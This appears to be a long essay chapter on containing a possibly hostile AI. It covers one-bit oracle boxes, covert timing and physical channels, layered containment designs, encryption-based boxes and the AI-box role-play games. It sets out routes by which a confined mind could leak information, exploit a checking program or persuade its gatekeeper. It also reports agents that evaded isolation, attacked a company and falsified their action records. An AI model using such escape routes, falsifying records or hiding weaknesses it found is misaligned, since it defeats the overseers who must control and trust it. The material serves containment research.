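When Bob called the device useless, Alice first suggested asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is provable. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code had no comments, that a draft in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages, and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

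The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed it proved the right statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported more than a year earlier. The mathematicians were in almost the same position as the operators of a provability oracle. They had a theorem fixed in advance, a proof they couldn't follow and a trustworthy 1, and they accepted the result.

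This was one of many such results. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI had used 10,000 autonomous agents to obtain its Navier–Stokes proof in September. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October included about 290 theorems with Lean code, although according to Xena, the code in around 38 cases didn't state the paper's main theorem. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

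These results show that an AI can prove theorems that had defeated people for generations, and that people can trust such a proof without understanding it. They also weaken the charge of uselessness, because some security questions can be stated as theorems. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, proved that their code was correct, but Langley notes that they spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software. AI can now do much of that work. For example, Breitner began working on a trustworthy checker with Claude at the end of July 2026, and Lean was shipping the result, con-leche, by mid-October. Operators could similarly ask for a proof that a box's software keeps its programs isolated from each other. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that it would soon be feasible to build powerful AIs that provably meet requirements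 written by people, and that this was the only way to guarantee control. The results of 2026 support their optimism about finding proofs, but not about writing the requirements.

Yudkowsky's objection applies even to his own example. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a bare 1 would confirm them all, but people could already use those results by assuming it. A reader of Christiano's post asked in 2010 what a proof would add, and another replied that proofs of such problems usually reveal deeper structures that mathematicians can use elsewhere. A provability oracle destroys the proof, so those structures are lost too. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas in the proof's 17 million lines. Mathematicians could not do this if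 a sealed box had produced the proof and released only the bit.

Nor did developers restrict themselves to provability oracles. OpenAI's proof came from thousands of agents, which is what Yudkowsky and alexei would have predicted.

Few questions about whether a mind is safe can be stated as theorems. "This program never writes outside its own memory" can be, because it concerns only the program and the machine. Proving "This mind will not deceive its operators" would require a definition of deception and a mathematical model of the people and the world the mind will deal with, and the proof would apply only to that model. In the factory example, a hostile mind could give a valid proof that it never takes more than half of the 10,000 simulated units. The theorem would still be true even if the mind took everything once the operators put it in charge of a real factory.

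## How more than one bit gets out: timing, silence and physical leaks

A box that prints a 0 or a 1 can also print it early, late or not at all, and the computer inside warms the room. If the mind can control any of these, and anything outside responds to them, it can send out more than one bit. Every safety argument so far has assumed that the box lets out only what its designers intended.

### Lampson's confinement problem

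Computer scientists have studied this problem for half a century. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program might calculate the customer's tax, for example, and its owner might like to know the customer's income. To confine the program, the customer must make sure that nothing it does can pass the figures to its owner. If the program gets the tax wrong, the customer has the wrong figure as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

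Lampson listed three kinds of channel through which a program can leak data. Storage channels are anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are ones that designers build in, such as the bill for using the program, which could hide data in the exact amount. Covert channels are ones that designers don't intend, such as the load on the computer. A program that keeps the computer busy slows down other programs, and one of them can detect the slowdown.

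The output of a sealed probe is like a bill that can come to only two amounts. Lampson thought that restricting the form of a bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Cutting it to zero requires a stronger rule called masking, which lets the customer determine everything that goes into the channel. The customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the service's owner can only accept or refuse it. For covert channels, the operating system must enforce the customer's choice, perhaps by slowing the program down. But masking works only on known channels, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

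Lampson's leaks also need an accomplice, the program's owner, who knows what to look for. A hostile mind doesn't need one if the operators themselves react to a leak, for example by calling a meeting because the machine stopped early.

If there is an accomplice, such as another AI, even a tiny leak may be dangerous. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how much information leaks doesn't generally limit the harm. Two intelligent agents can each work out which fact would do the most damage, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis, and then convey it in one bit. This is consistent with the 2ⁿ bound, which offers no protection when even random bits would be dangerous. If an accomplice will attack on a 1, for example, a coin flip could trigger the attack. But operators who don't know about the accomplice would badly underestimate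 the risk from random bits.

### Counting the outcomes

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the capacity of a channel without noise depends on all the outputs it can produce. The operators therefore can't just count the symbols on the display. The table gives the number of outcomes for four versions of a box that can display only a 0 or a 1. The last column assumes, as before, that a random choice among the outcomes would lead to disaster one time in a million.

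| What the mind can choose | Outcomes | Bits | Highest possible risk under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, at a preset time | 2 | 1 | 2 in a million |
| 0, 1 or silence | 3 | 1.6 | 3 in a million |
| 0 or 1, in any second of an hour | 7,200 | 12.8 | 0.72% |
| 0 or 1, in any thousandth of a second of an hour | 7,200,000 | 22.8 | no limit |

Silence adds little. It gives the mind a third possible output besides the two values of the bit, which raises the maximum from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6. Timing adds far more. If the mind can choose which second of an hour to answer in, it has 3,600 options, which add up to log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8 bits, to the original one. A finer clock raises that number further. Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of an action can in principle carry an unlimited amount of information.

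In practice the number of outcomes may be much smaller, because two moments count as separate outcomes only if something outside responds to them differently. If nobody records when the answer appeared and a clerk collects it the next morning, an answer in any of the 3,600 seconds has the same effect. Careful operators who log the time of every event would reopen the timing channel.

Progress reports cause a similar problem. Many tools for checking software ignore what a program reveals by failing to finish, on the assumption that this is at most one bit per run. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that this holds only for programs that output nothing until they end. A program with harmless intermediate outputs can reveal a whole secret by where it stops. For example, a progress bar that counts from 1% to 100% can freeze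 at any of a hundred points, which conveys about 6.6 bits. This leak is slow, because a counter would have to run to about a million to convey 20 bits. A sealed probe can avoid it by displaying nothing until the end.

### A fixed time and a fixed meaning for silence

The standard remedies are to release the bit at a preset time, treat silence as one of the two answers, and run the mind only once.

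Suppose the factory test is due to report at noon. Before the run, the engineers store a 1, meaning "abandon the design", in the memory cell that will hold the answer. The counter can change the 1 to a 0 only after a complete run in which the AI never passed 5,000 units. At noon, a separate clock that the AI can't reach releases whatever the cell contains. If the AI crashes the simulation or prolongs it past noon, the operators read a 1. The AI may still choose between 0 and 1, but it gains nothing from silence or delay. A provability oracle has similar protection against silence, because a mind that refuses to submit a proof produces a 0.

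Processing a message can never increase the information it carries about its source, a theorem that *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* also relies on. A small fixed program that turns everything the mind does into a 0 or a 1 therefore limits the output to one bit, however complicated the mind's behaviour, as long as the program's timing is also fixed.

This means the operators must wait until noon even if the run ended at nine, and they lose the result of a run that needed until one. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) offers a compromise for systems that have to keep producing outputs. A separate program delays each output so that the timing carries no more than a chosen amount of information, and a stricter limit reduces performance more. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, similarly groups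 an agent's requests into fixed time windows and pads its outputs to a fixed size. The paper concedes that the design can't eliminate covert channels, partly because an agent can send a signal just by choosing whether to make a request, and aims to make the remaining channels too narrow to be of much use.

The operators must also keep to their plan when something odd happens. Engineers naturally want to open up a crashed machine to find out why it failed. If they do, "crash and investigation" becomes a third outcome that the mind can choose.

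Restarting the machine after a crash is also risky, because a mind that could remember earlier attempts could choose how many times to crash before answering. With up to seven restarts, it could send about four bits instead of one. Lampson's first rule forbids a confined program to keep anything from one call to the next. If the box also restarts from identical conditions with the same random seed, a mind that crashed it once will crash it again on every restart.

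### Heat, radio waves and effects nobody has listed

A preset release time does not prevent leaks through the machine's physical side effects. Every computer uses electricity and gives off heat and radio waves, and these can vary with what it is calculating. Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, includes heat, noise and power consumption among covert channels. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy mention in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that an AI might convey a message through its power use, and they presume that there are other ways nobody knows about yet.

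Designers can't list every such effect because they describe a computer by its 0s and 1s, and a physical machine has countless properties that this description leaves out. Any property that varies with the computation is a possible channel if something outside can respond to it. Future instruments may detect effects that today's can't, and a mind far cleverer than the designers may notice an effect they never considered. Proofs about the box's software don't solve this, because they cover only the properties included in the mathematical model of the machine.

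Even a faint leak can carry a message. Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get one through a noisy channel as long as the effect isn't zero, though it may take a very long time. At a thousandth of a bit per second, a box would leak 3.6 bits in an hour and more than 31,000 in a year, so much less gets out if runs are short. Shielding and distance also help, because a leak does nothing unless it reaches something that responds to it.

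An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from every network, has another weakness, which is that people carry things across it. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, notes that removable storage devices have breached air gaps in practice, and explains why an inspection can miss the danger. Takashita simulated a network whose connections changed in a repeating cycle of 14 steps. An inspector who looked at a random moment would see no link between the two halves of the network 93% of the time, but over a full cycle there were 8,192 links to block. Similarly, an air gap looks intact at almost any moment, but its security depends on the few occasions when somebody moves data across it. The operators of a sealed probe do this only twice, when they load the starting conditions and when they take out the bit.

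### Containers with several layers

Designers can't be sure of finding every leak, so they try not to depend on any single barrier. Besides blocking unintended channels, Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to protect test records from tampering, keep simultaneous tests from communicating, and include tripwires, which are checks that shut the AI down if it does something forbidden. An air gap does little to meet these requirements. Babcock and colleagues proposed overlapping layers of defence, so that an AI must break through one layer before it can probe the next, and may set off an alarm on the way.

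Adding barriers reduces the risk less than multiplying their failure rates would imply, because a mind clever enough to break one barrier is more likely than most to break the others. Three barriers that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail together one time in a million if their failures were independent, but more often against such a mind. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues reported that every major software isolation product they examined had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of them could withstand a mind cleverer than people.

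For such a mind they recommended "heavy containment". This would restrict the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, and could also mean putting the computers in a very inaccessible place or running the AI under encryption, so that anything it leaked would be meaningless. They saw containment as a way to test AIs while developers make them safe, not as a long-term solution.

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *GUILLOTINE*, propose a more detailed design. It is based on a hypervisor, a program that runs other software in a separate compartment and controls its access to the hardware. Guillotine has four layers:

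| Layer | What it is for | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Runs the AI and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory, so that the AI can't study its guard through shared circuits | The chips match their design, and inspectors would notice tampering |
| Software | Monitors every request the AI makes to an outside device, and can block it | The code has no exploitable bugs, and a detector can recognise dangerous behaviour |
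| Physical | Disconnects the machine, or destroys it by fire or flooding | The switches work, and enough of the administrators are honest |
| Policy | Obliges developers to run dangerous AIs on such a system | Governments pass the laws and enforce them |

Seven administrators control six levels of isolation, from normal operation to destruction. Five must agree to loosen the restrictions, but only three to tighten them. An AI that had won over four administrators could not get the restrictions loosened, and the other three could still shut it down. If the hypervisor and the control desk lose contact, the system disconnects itself and powers down.

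The detector is the weakest part of the design. Mickens and colleagues sketch some ways to build one but otherwise assume somebody else will supply it, and the blind audits and probes for deception show how hard one would be to build. In normal operation the AI can send long messages and use outside devices, so the design relies heavily on the detector to catch any misuse of them.

A sealed probe could use the same hardware more strictly. Mickens and colleagues describe a "severed" level, at which the AI has no outside connections but the hypervisor's processors can still read its memory. The operators could keep the mind at this level throughout, let an instrument send out one bit, and then go straight to destruction.

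### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to read the evidence, so some of its more detailed findings are uncertain.

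The agents communicated through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. In Lampson's terms this was a storage channel, which he thought was fairly easy to block once identified. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but that the leaders handling a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The test environments therefore failed two of the requirements that Babcock and colleagues had set out ten years earlier, because simultaneous tests could communicate and agents could tamper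 with the records.

These environments were very different from a one-bit box. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which could run commands and use a shared service connected to the internet. A sealed probe holds one mind that can't request anything, because the engineers load everything it needs before they seal the probe. The agents had much easier ways out than timing or heat, so the incident is weak evidence about whether designers can close those channels.

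It does show that current AIs will look for unintended channels without being told to, and can find ones that a leading laboratory has missed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. OpenAI has since begun building more isolated environments and restricting internet access. But it had provided the shared service because the agents needed software for their work, and similar conveniences may tempt operators of sealed probes. If they ran many probes at once on shared computers or storage, the minds might be able to communicate and coordinate their answers, even if each box displayed only one bit.

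## Running the mind under encryption

Heat and radio waves can carry a message out of a box only because they vary with what the mind is doing. Designers can try to block every such effect, or make the machine's activity look the same from outside whatever the mind does. Babcock and colleagues suggested doing the second by running the AI under encryption. This requires fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data, or run an encrypted program, without being able to read it.

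### Arithmetic on numbers nobody can read

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but people have to decrypt the data before they can use it. With homomorphic encryption, a computer that lacks the key can do the work and return an encrypted answer. Rovida (2025), in *Homomorphic encryption*, gives the simplest case as a formula:

a + b = dec(enc(a) + enc(b))

Here enc means encrypt and dec means decrypt. An untrusted computer adds two encrypted numbers without learning either, and the key's owner decrypts the sum.

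A toy scheme shows how this can work. Let the secret key be the odd number 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds to it a small random even number and a large random multiple of 1,001. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 52 × 1,001 = 52,059, and another is 1 + 10 + 38 × 1,001 = 38,049. To decrypt, the owner divides by 1,001 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

If a computer without the key adds the two encrypted numbers, it gets 90,108. The remainder is 18, which is even, so the sum decrypts to 0. If it multiplies them instead, it gets 1,980,792,891. The remainder is 77, which is odd, so the product decrypts to 1. Adding therefore acts as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and multiplying acts as AND, which gives 1 when both are. These two operations and a constant 1 are enough to build any computer circuit, so in principle the computer could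 run any program on bits it can't read.

The small even numbers are called noise. Without them, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, and anyone could find the key by looking for a common factor. But multiplying makes the noise grow, as when the remainders 7 and 11 became 77. If the computer multiplied again by an encrypted 1 with a remainder of 15, the remainders would multiply to 1,155. That is larger than the key, so dividing by the key would leave 154, which is even, and the result would wrongly decrypt to 0. *Fully homomorphic encryption*, a set of lecture slides, describes each multiplication as using up one level of headroom.

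In 2009, Craig Gentry published a remedy called bootstrapping. The computer runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise, without revealing the bit or the key to the computer. By repeating this step, the computer can keep computing for as long as the operators like.

### Christiano's box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano proposed using Gentry's discovery to contain a mind. The post imagines a self-improving AI called Hal, which would probably destroy the world if released but is clever enough to design a friendly AI. The scheme has seven steps:

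1. The operators create a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and keep the secret key well away from the machine.
2. They encrypt Hal, along with whatever data about the world it needs.
3. A computer runs the encrypted Hal for a fixed number of steps and produces an encrypted output.
4. The operators destroy Hal and keep only this output.
5. A small checking program, which Christiano calls the arbiter, tests the output under encryption. Its verdict is a single encrypted bit.
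6. The operators decrypt that bit. If it is a 0, they stop.
7. If it is a 1, the output contains the code of an AI that has passed the arbiter's test for friendliness. They run this AI, still under encryption, and decrypt one message from it.

Christiano argued that the operators can use homomorphic encryption to hide both Hal and the data Hal works on, because a program is just data to the interpreter that runs it. He was answering readers who thought the encryption could hide only the data.

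The operators of a sealed probe would stop after the sixth step. In the factory example, the AI, the simulated factory and the counter would all run under encryption, and the operators would decrypt only the counter's 0 or 1.

### What the encryption guarantees

According to Christiano, running the encrypted AI has no "computationally detectable effect" on the rest of the world until the operators decrypt something. The argument is by contradiction. Suppose encrypted Hal could make a fire in the machine room more likely. A smoke detector would then help distinguish encrypted Hal from an encrypted program that adds up random numbers. But if the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can tell two encrypted messages of the same length apart, so encrypted Hal can't detectably change the chance of a fire.

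More exactly, let A be any event outside the box that a feasible computation could recognise. Then

|P(A when the mind runs) − P(A when a harmless program runs)| ≤ ε

where both programs have the same length and run for the same number of steps. If the encryption is secure, designers can make ε as small as they like by using longer keys.

The 2ⁿ bound carries over almost unchanged. Let p be the chance of disaster if the box runs a harmless program and the operators act on a random bit. If they run the mind instead and decrypt one bit, the chance of disaster is at most 2 × (p + ε). This assumes that decrypting the bit leaks nothing else.

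This is a much stronger defence against physical leaks than shielding, because the designers don't have to list the leaks. Heat, radio waves and effects nobody has thought of all depend on the encrypted numbers, which look random whatever the mind is thinking. One reader suggested that the AI could send Morse code by alternating long and short computations. Christiano replied that an encrypted program can't pause, because the computer runs the same steps in the same order whatever the hidden values are. Another reader thought the AI might use the public key to search for thoughts that produce a recognisable pattern when encrypted. But encryption adds fresh random numbers, and if the operators keep these secret, the AI can't work out what its thoughts look like when encrypted.

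The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The operators must keep the secret key and the random numbers away from the machine, and the software must carry out the scheme correctly. They must also fix the program's length and running time beforehand, because encryption doesn't hide these. Above all, the scheme must rely on a mathematical problem that is too hard for anything outside the box to solve. Nobody has proved that any suitable problem is that hard. Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

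### Certifying a mind built by a hostile one

Yudkowsky objected to the final step. It would be useful only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it built was friendly, but still couldn't build a friendly AI directly. He thought this combination very unlikely. The proof methods he had in mind were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions while an AI rewrote itself, and would not work on a finished mind from a hostile source. Another reader compared the idea to space suits for horses, which nobody had built because by the time people could reach the Moon they also had electric rovers.

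Christiano thought people were very unlikely to be able to build a friendly AI before a hostile one, and pointed out that the superintelligence would have to supply the proof as well as the AI. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would need only a formal language in which to define friendliness, though Christiano admitted that this might be as hard as the original problem. A supporter suggested that a theory of friendliness might take the form of equations whose solutions are all code for a friendly AI. People could check a solution by plugging it in, even if they could never have found it themselves.

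But a proof of friendliness would be only as good as its definition of friendliness. If the definition lets through even one kind of dangerous AI, a hostile superintelligence will look for that kind. Christiano later added in a note that certification wasn't the core of the post, and that the box was a general way to quarantine dangerous code and force its output through a filter. This claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for a sealed probe.

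### What the encryption leaves open

Encryption isolates the AI from the outside world but not from anything else running under the same encryption. If a flaw in the simulated factory lets the AI overwrite the counter, the AI can choose the output bit without the operators seeing it happen. A monitor such as the detector in Guillotine couldn't read the AI's requests unless it also ran under encryption, which would expose it to the AI.

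Readers raised the same worry about the arbiter. Hal can send the operators only one bit, but it can send the arbiter a message long enough to exploit a bug. Christiano's answer was to make the arbiter simple enough to prove correct and to run it only after destroying Hal, so that Hal's only influence is a fixed-length string. One reader suggested using two different arbiters, so that Hal would have to fool both. As with layers of containment, this helps less if their flaws aren't independent, and another reader answered that nobody could know that they are. A partial reply is that both arbiters receive the same message, so if they expect different programming languages, a message that takes over one may crash the other.

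The secret key is another weak point. Christiano noted that a computer using the key may give off radiation that reveals it, and suggested doing those computations on a quantum computer. Ordinary software leaks keys too. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) reports that the reference software for Kyber, an encryption system related to some homomorphic ones, has needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks.

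A curious operator may also misuse the key to decrypt output from Hal that the arbiter has rejected. Christiano hoped to replace the secret key with a restricted one that could open only approved outputs, but hadn't worked out how. In a much later comment, Christiano pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling a program so that people can run it and read its output without learning how it works. The operators could scramble a program that decrypts only the verdict, then destroy the original key. Christiano expected this to be even slower than homomorphic encryption. In the same comment, Christiano said the cryptography in the post was fine but no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

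Even if the box works perfectly, encryption doesn't make a reckless response plan any safer or a hostile mind's answers any more truthful.

### The cost

Encrypted computation is slow partly because each encrypted bit takes up far more space than an ordinary one, and each operation on it requires many ordinary operations. The computer must also compute both branches whenever the program reaches a fork, because it can't see which one an ordinary program would follow. To look up one item in memory without revealing which, it must read every item.

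In 2010, Christiano guessed that a program would run "a couple billion times slower" on dedicated hardware. At that rate, one second of ordinary computing would take more than 60 years. Later estimates range from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the cost of ordinary computing:

| Slowdown | Time for a run that normally takes an hour |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 days |
| 1,000 times | 6 weeks |
| 1,000,000 times | 114 years |

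Christiano thought that enough clever people working on the problem might reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 100. A reader noticed that a neural network would suit the method because its pattern of connections is fixed and the computer has to evaluate nearly all of it anyway. Nearly all leading AIs are now neural networks, so this removes one source of waste, but each multiplication is still slow under encryption.

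With this overhead, a company is very unlikely to train or sell a leading AI under encryption when its rivals don't. A sealed probe is a better candidate because it needs only one run, which can be short. At the low end of the range, operators might accept a six-week wait to test a mind they seriously fear. At the high end, encryption would cancel out the speed advantage of Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the jailers.

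### Splitting the mind between three computers

Two other approaches don't rely on mathematical problems being hard to solve. The first is encryption with perfect secrecy, which even unlimited computing power could not break. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023) describes a plan to use a homomorphic scheme of this kind that runs only on quantum computers. Terrisse later found a way to extract information about the hidden program and concluded that the scheme was flawed.

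In July 2026, Terrisse's *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* proposed secure multi-party computation instead. This technique, which two groups of researchers discovered independently in the 1980s, splits a program between several computers so that none of them learns anything about it.

Suppose the secret is 5. The operators draw a line that has height 5 at position 0 and a random slope, say 2. They give each of three computers one point on the line: 7 at position 1, 9 at position 2 and 11 at position 3. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but a single point fits every possible secret equally well. (For this to be exactly true, the numbers must come from a finite set that wraps round like a clock.)

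The computers can now do arithmetic on secrets they don't know. Suppose they hold a second secret, 3, as the points 7, 11 and 15 on a line with slope 4. Each computer adds its own two numbers, which gives 14, 20 and 26. These points lie on a line whose height at position 0 is 8, the sum of 5 and 3. If each computer multiplies its two numbers instead, the results are 49, 99 and 165. These lie on a curve whose height at position 0 is 15, the product of 5 and 3. It takes three points to determine this curve, so the method needs at least three computers. The computers must exchange messages to turn the curve back into a line before they can multiply again.

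Terrisse ran a large pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that can in principle carry out any computation. It ran only three times slower than without the protocol, and Terrisse says a grid of that size would be almost impossible to run under homomorphic encryption. But all three computers were simulated inside one program, so their messages took no time to arrive. Terrisse recommends putting real computers at least a kilometre apart, because researchers have confirmed covert channels between isolated machines at distances of up to 87.5 metres. Light takes about 3.3 millionths of a second to travel a kilometre, so a program that needed a billion exchanges one after another would be delayed by nearly an hour. The computers can reduce this delay by doing many multiplications in parallel, and neural networks allow a lot of that.

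The method replaces a mathematical assumption with a physical one, that no two computers combine their data. A leak from one computer is harmless because its numbers are random. But anything that responded to the numbers in two computers at once could in principle respond to the mind, and the computers must be connected for the method to work. The method is better than homomorphic encryption if the operators trust distance and guarded cables more than they trust the mathematical assumption.

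### The lattice results of November 2026

The security of most homomorphic encryption depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The best known is Learning With Errors (LWE). Someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many equations about them, each with a small random error. Anyone could solve the exact equations with school algebra, but the errors seem to make the secret extremely hard to find, even for quantum computers.

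With 1,000 unknowns, a set of 1,000 equations needs a million random coefficients, so the keys are very large. A variant called Ring-LWE uses a single list of 1,000 coefficients and gets all the equations by shifting it one place at a time. This saves much space and work, but it gives the lattice a structure that an attacker might exploit. Module-LWE lies between the two and uses a square grid of such lists. The number of lists along each side of the grid is called the rank, and Ring-LWE is the case of rank one.

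The homomorphic schemes BGV, BFV and CKKS normally rely on Ring-LWE, while FHEW and TFHE combine it with plain LWE. Gentry's original scheme relied on a related structure, ideal lattices. That scheme isn't safe against quantum computers, at least with the usual choice of structure, although Christiano said in the discussion of his 2010 post that he believed it was. As the cr.yp.to blog explains, years of work by several researchers led to a fast quantum attack, which Biasse and Song set out in detail in 2025.

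On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by a Claude model, on a wider family of structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, says that the attack covers some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. For a fixed rank, the attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the length of the lists. Cryptographers had expected growth closer to 2ⁿ. If these formulas were exact, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, rather than from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

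The attack actually needs far more computation, and the result does not lead to a practical break. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the US cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks on those versions need less computation but are still far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the new attack outperforms them only when n is extremely large, while the standards use values of 256, 512 or 1,024.

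Homomorphic schemes typically use values of n in the thousands or tens of thousands. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Scott Aaronson added that the computation the attack needs grows exponentially with a power of the rank. This helps protect ML-KEM, which reaches higher security levels by raising the rank, but it helps Ring-LWE much less. If someone improves the attack, homomorphic encryption could therefore become vulnerable before the standards do, although Ryan notes that the size of the errors and other settings also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

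In the same work, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. According to CIRG, its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured systems. Designers can build fully homomorphic encryption on plain LWE, but the keys are larger and computation is slower. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking "why dance on the ledge?" when the US standards agency chose structured lattices. The case for accepting larger keys and slower computation is much stronger for a box meant to hold a hostile superintelligence than for web browsing.

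AI has threatened lattice cryptography in another way. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, turns this result into an attack on Ring-LWE that needs no quantum computer. This attack has no practical use either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

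At least one AI attack has been closer to practice. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Mythos Preview broke two test keys for HAWK-256, a version of the proposed signature scheme HAWK, in a few hours on one server. HAWK was only a candidate standard, and nobody had deployed it.

### When AIs study the mathematics of the box

In 2010, one reader predicted that a superintelligence would break the encryption. Christiano replied that if the mathematical assumptions hold, there is "no opportunity for an AI to outthink me". It is still true that the mind's intelligence wouldn't help it in that case, but the designers now have less reason to be confident in the assumptions. Much of their confidence came from experts' failure to break these systems after years of trying. That failure is weaker evidence once an AI has found an attack that the experts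 missed, and a mind worth putting in such a box might be much better at mathematics than that AI.

Knowing how to break the encryption would not by itself let the mind out. The mind exists only inside the encrypted computation and can't see the encrypted numbers that represent it. Something outside would have to carry out the attack, and heat or stray radio waves can't run a quantum algorithm. So if Ring-LWE turned out to be easy for quantum computers, the operators would lose their proof that nothing outside can respond to the mind, but the mind might still be contained. The danger would be an accomplice with a quantum computer, such as another AI, or anyone who had kept a copy of the encrypted mind. This is a good reason to destroy the encrypted copy as well as the key after the run.

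Operators can also use AIs to test the box before relying on it. CIRG urges AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how hard the models tried. Such reports are useful if the models really tried. But a hostile model that found a weakness in the encryption used for boxes would have a reason to hide it, and operators couldn't tell this from an honest failure, as with a withheld proof.

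For ordinary messages, CIRG recommends combining encryption systems based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all. Operators could do the same with a box by running one homomorphic scheme inside another, but the slowdowns would multiply, so two layers that each made the mind 1,000 times slower would together make it a million times slower.

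## The people who read the bit

Even if the encryption holds, somebody has to decrypt the bit and read it, and that person may be easier to compromise than the box. Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2002, writing that "Humans are not secure."

### The AI-box games

People had been telling Yudkowsky that an AI could do no harm if it could only exchange text with its programmers, because they could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky replied that a superhuman AI would make them want to release it, and proposed a role-play to settle the matter. He would play the AI, and a doubter would play the gatekeeper, who could let it out. They would chat privately in text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the gatekeeper did not release the AI.

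After two games, Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules. The AI player may lie and use any argument or emotional pressure, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper may be illogical, drop out of character or just keep refusing, but must go on talking until the time is up. Only a deliberate release counts, so the AI can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words. Other rules help the AI. The AI player decides how any test of the AI turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one and both players must assume it is real. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and can't consult anyone.

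Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list in July 2002 that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on thinking they were safe.

Other people took up the game. In 2013, Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported playing the AI and beating SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won every previous game. SoundLogic had estimated at most a 10% chance of losing. Tuxedage had prepared 30 or 40 lines of attack. A third person read the log and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. When a reader later asked whether SoundLogic stood by the decision, SoundLogic said no and described having gone through a "let the AI out of the box phase".

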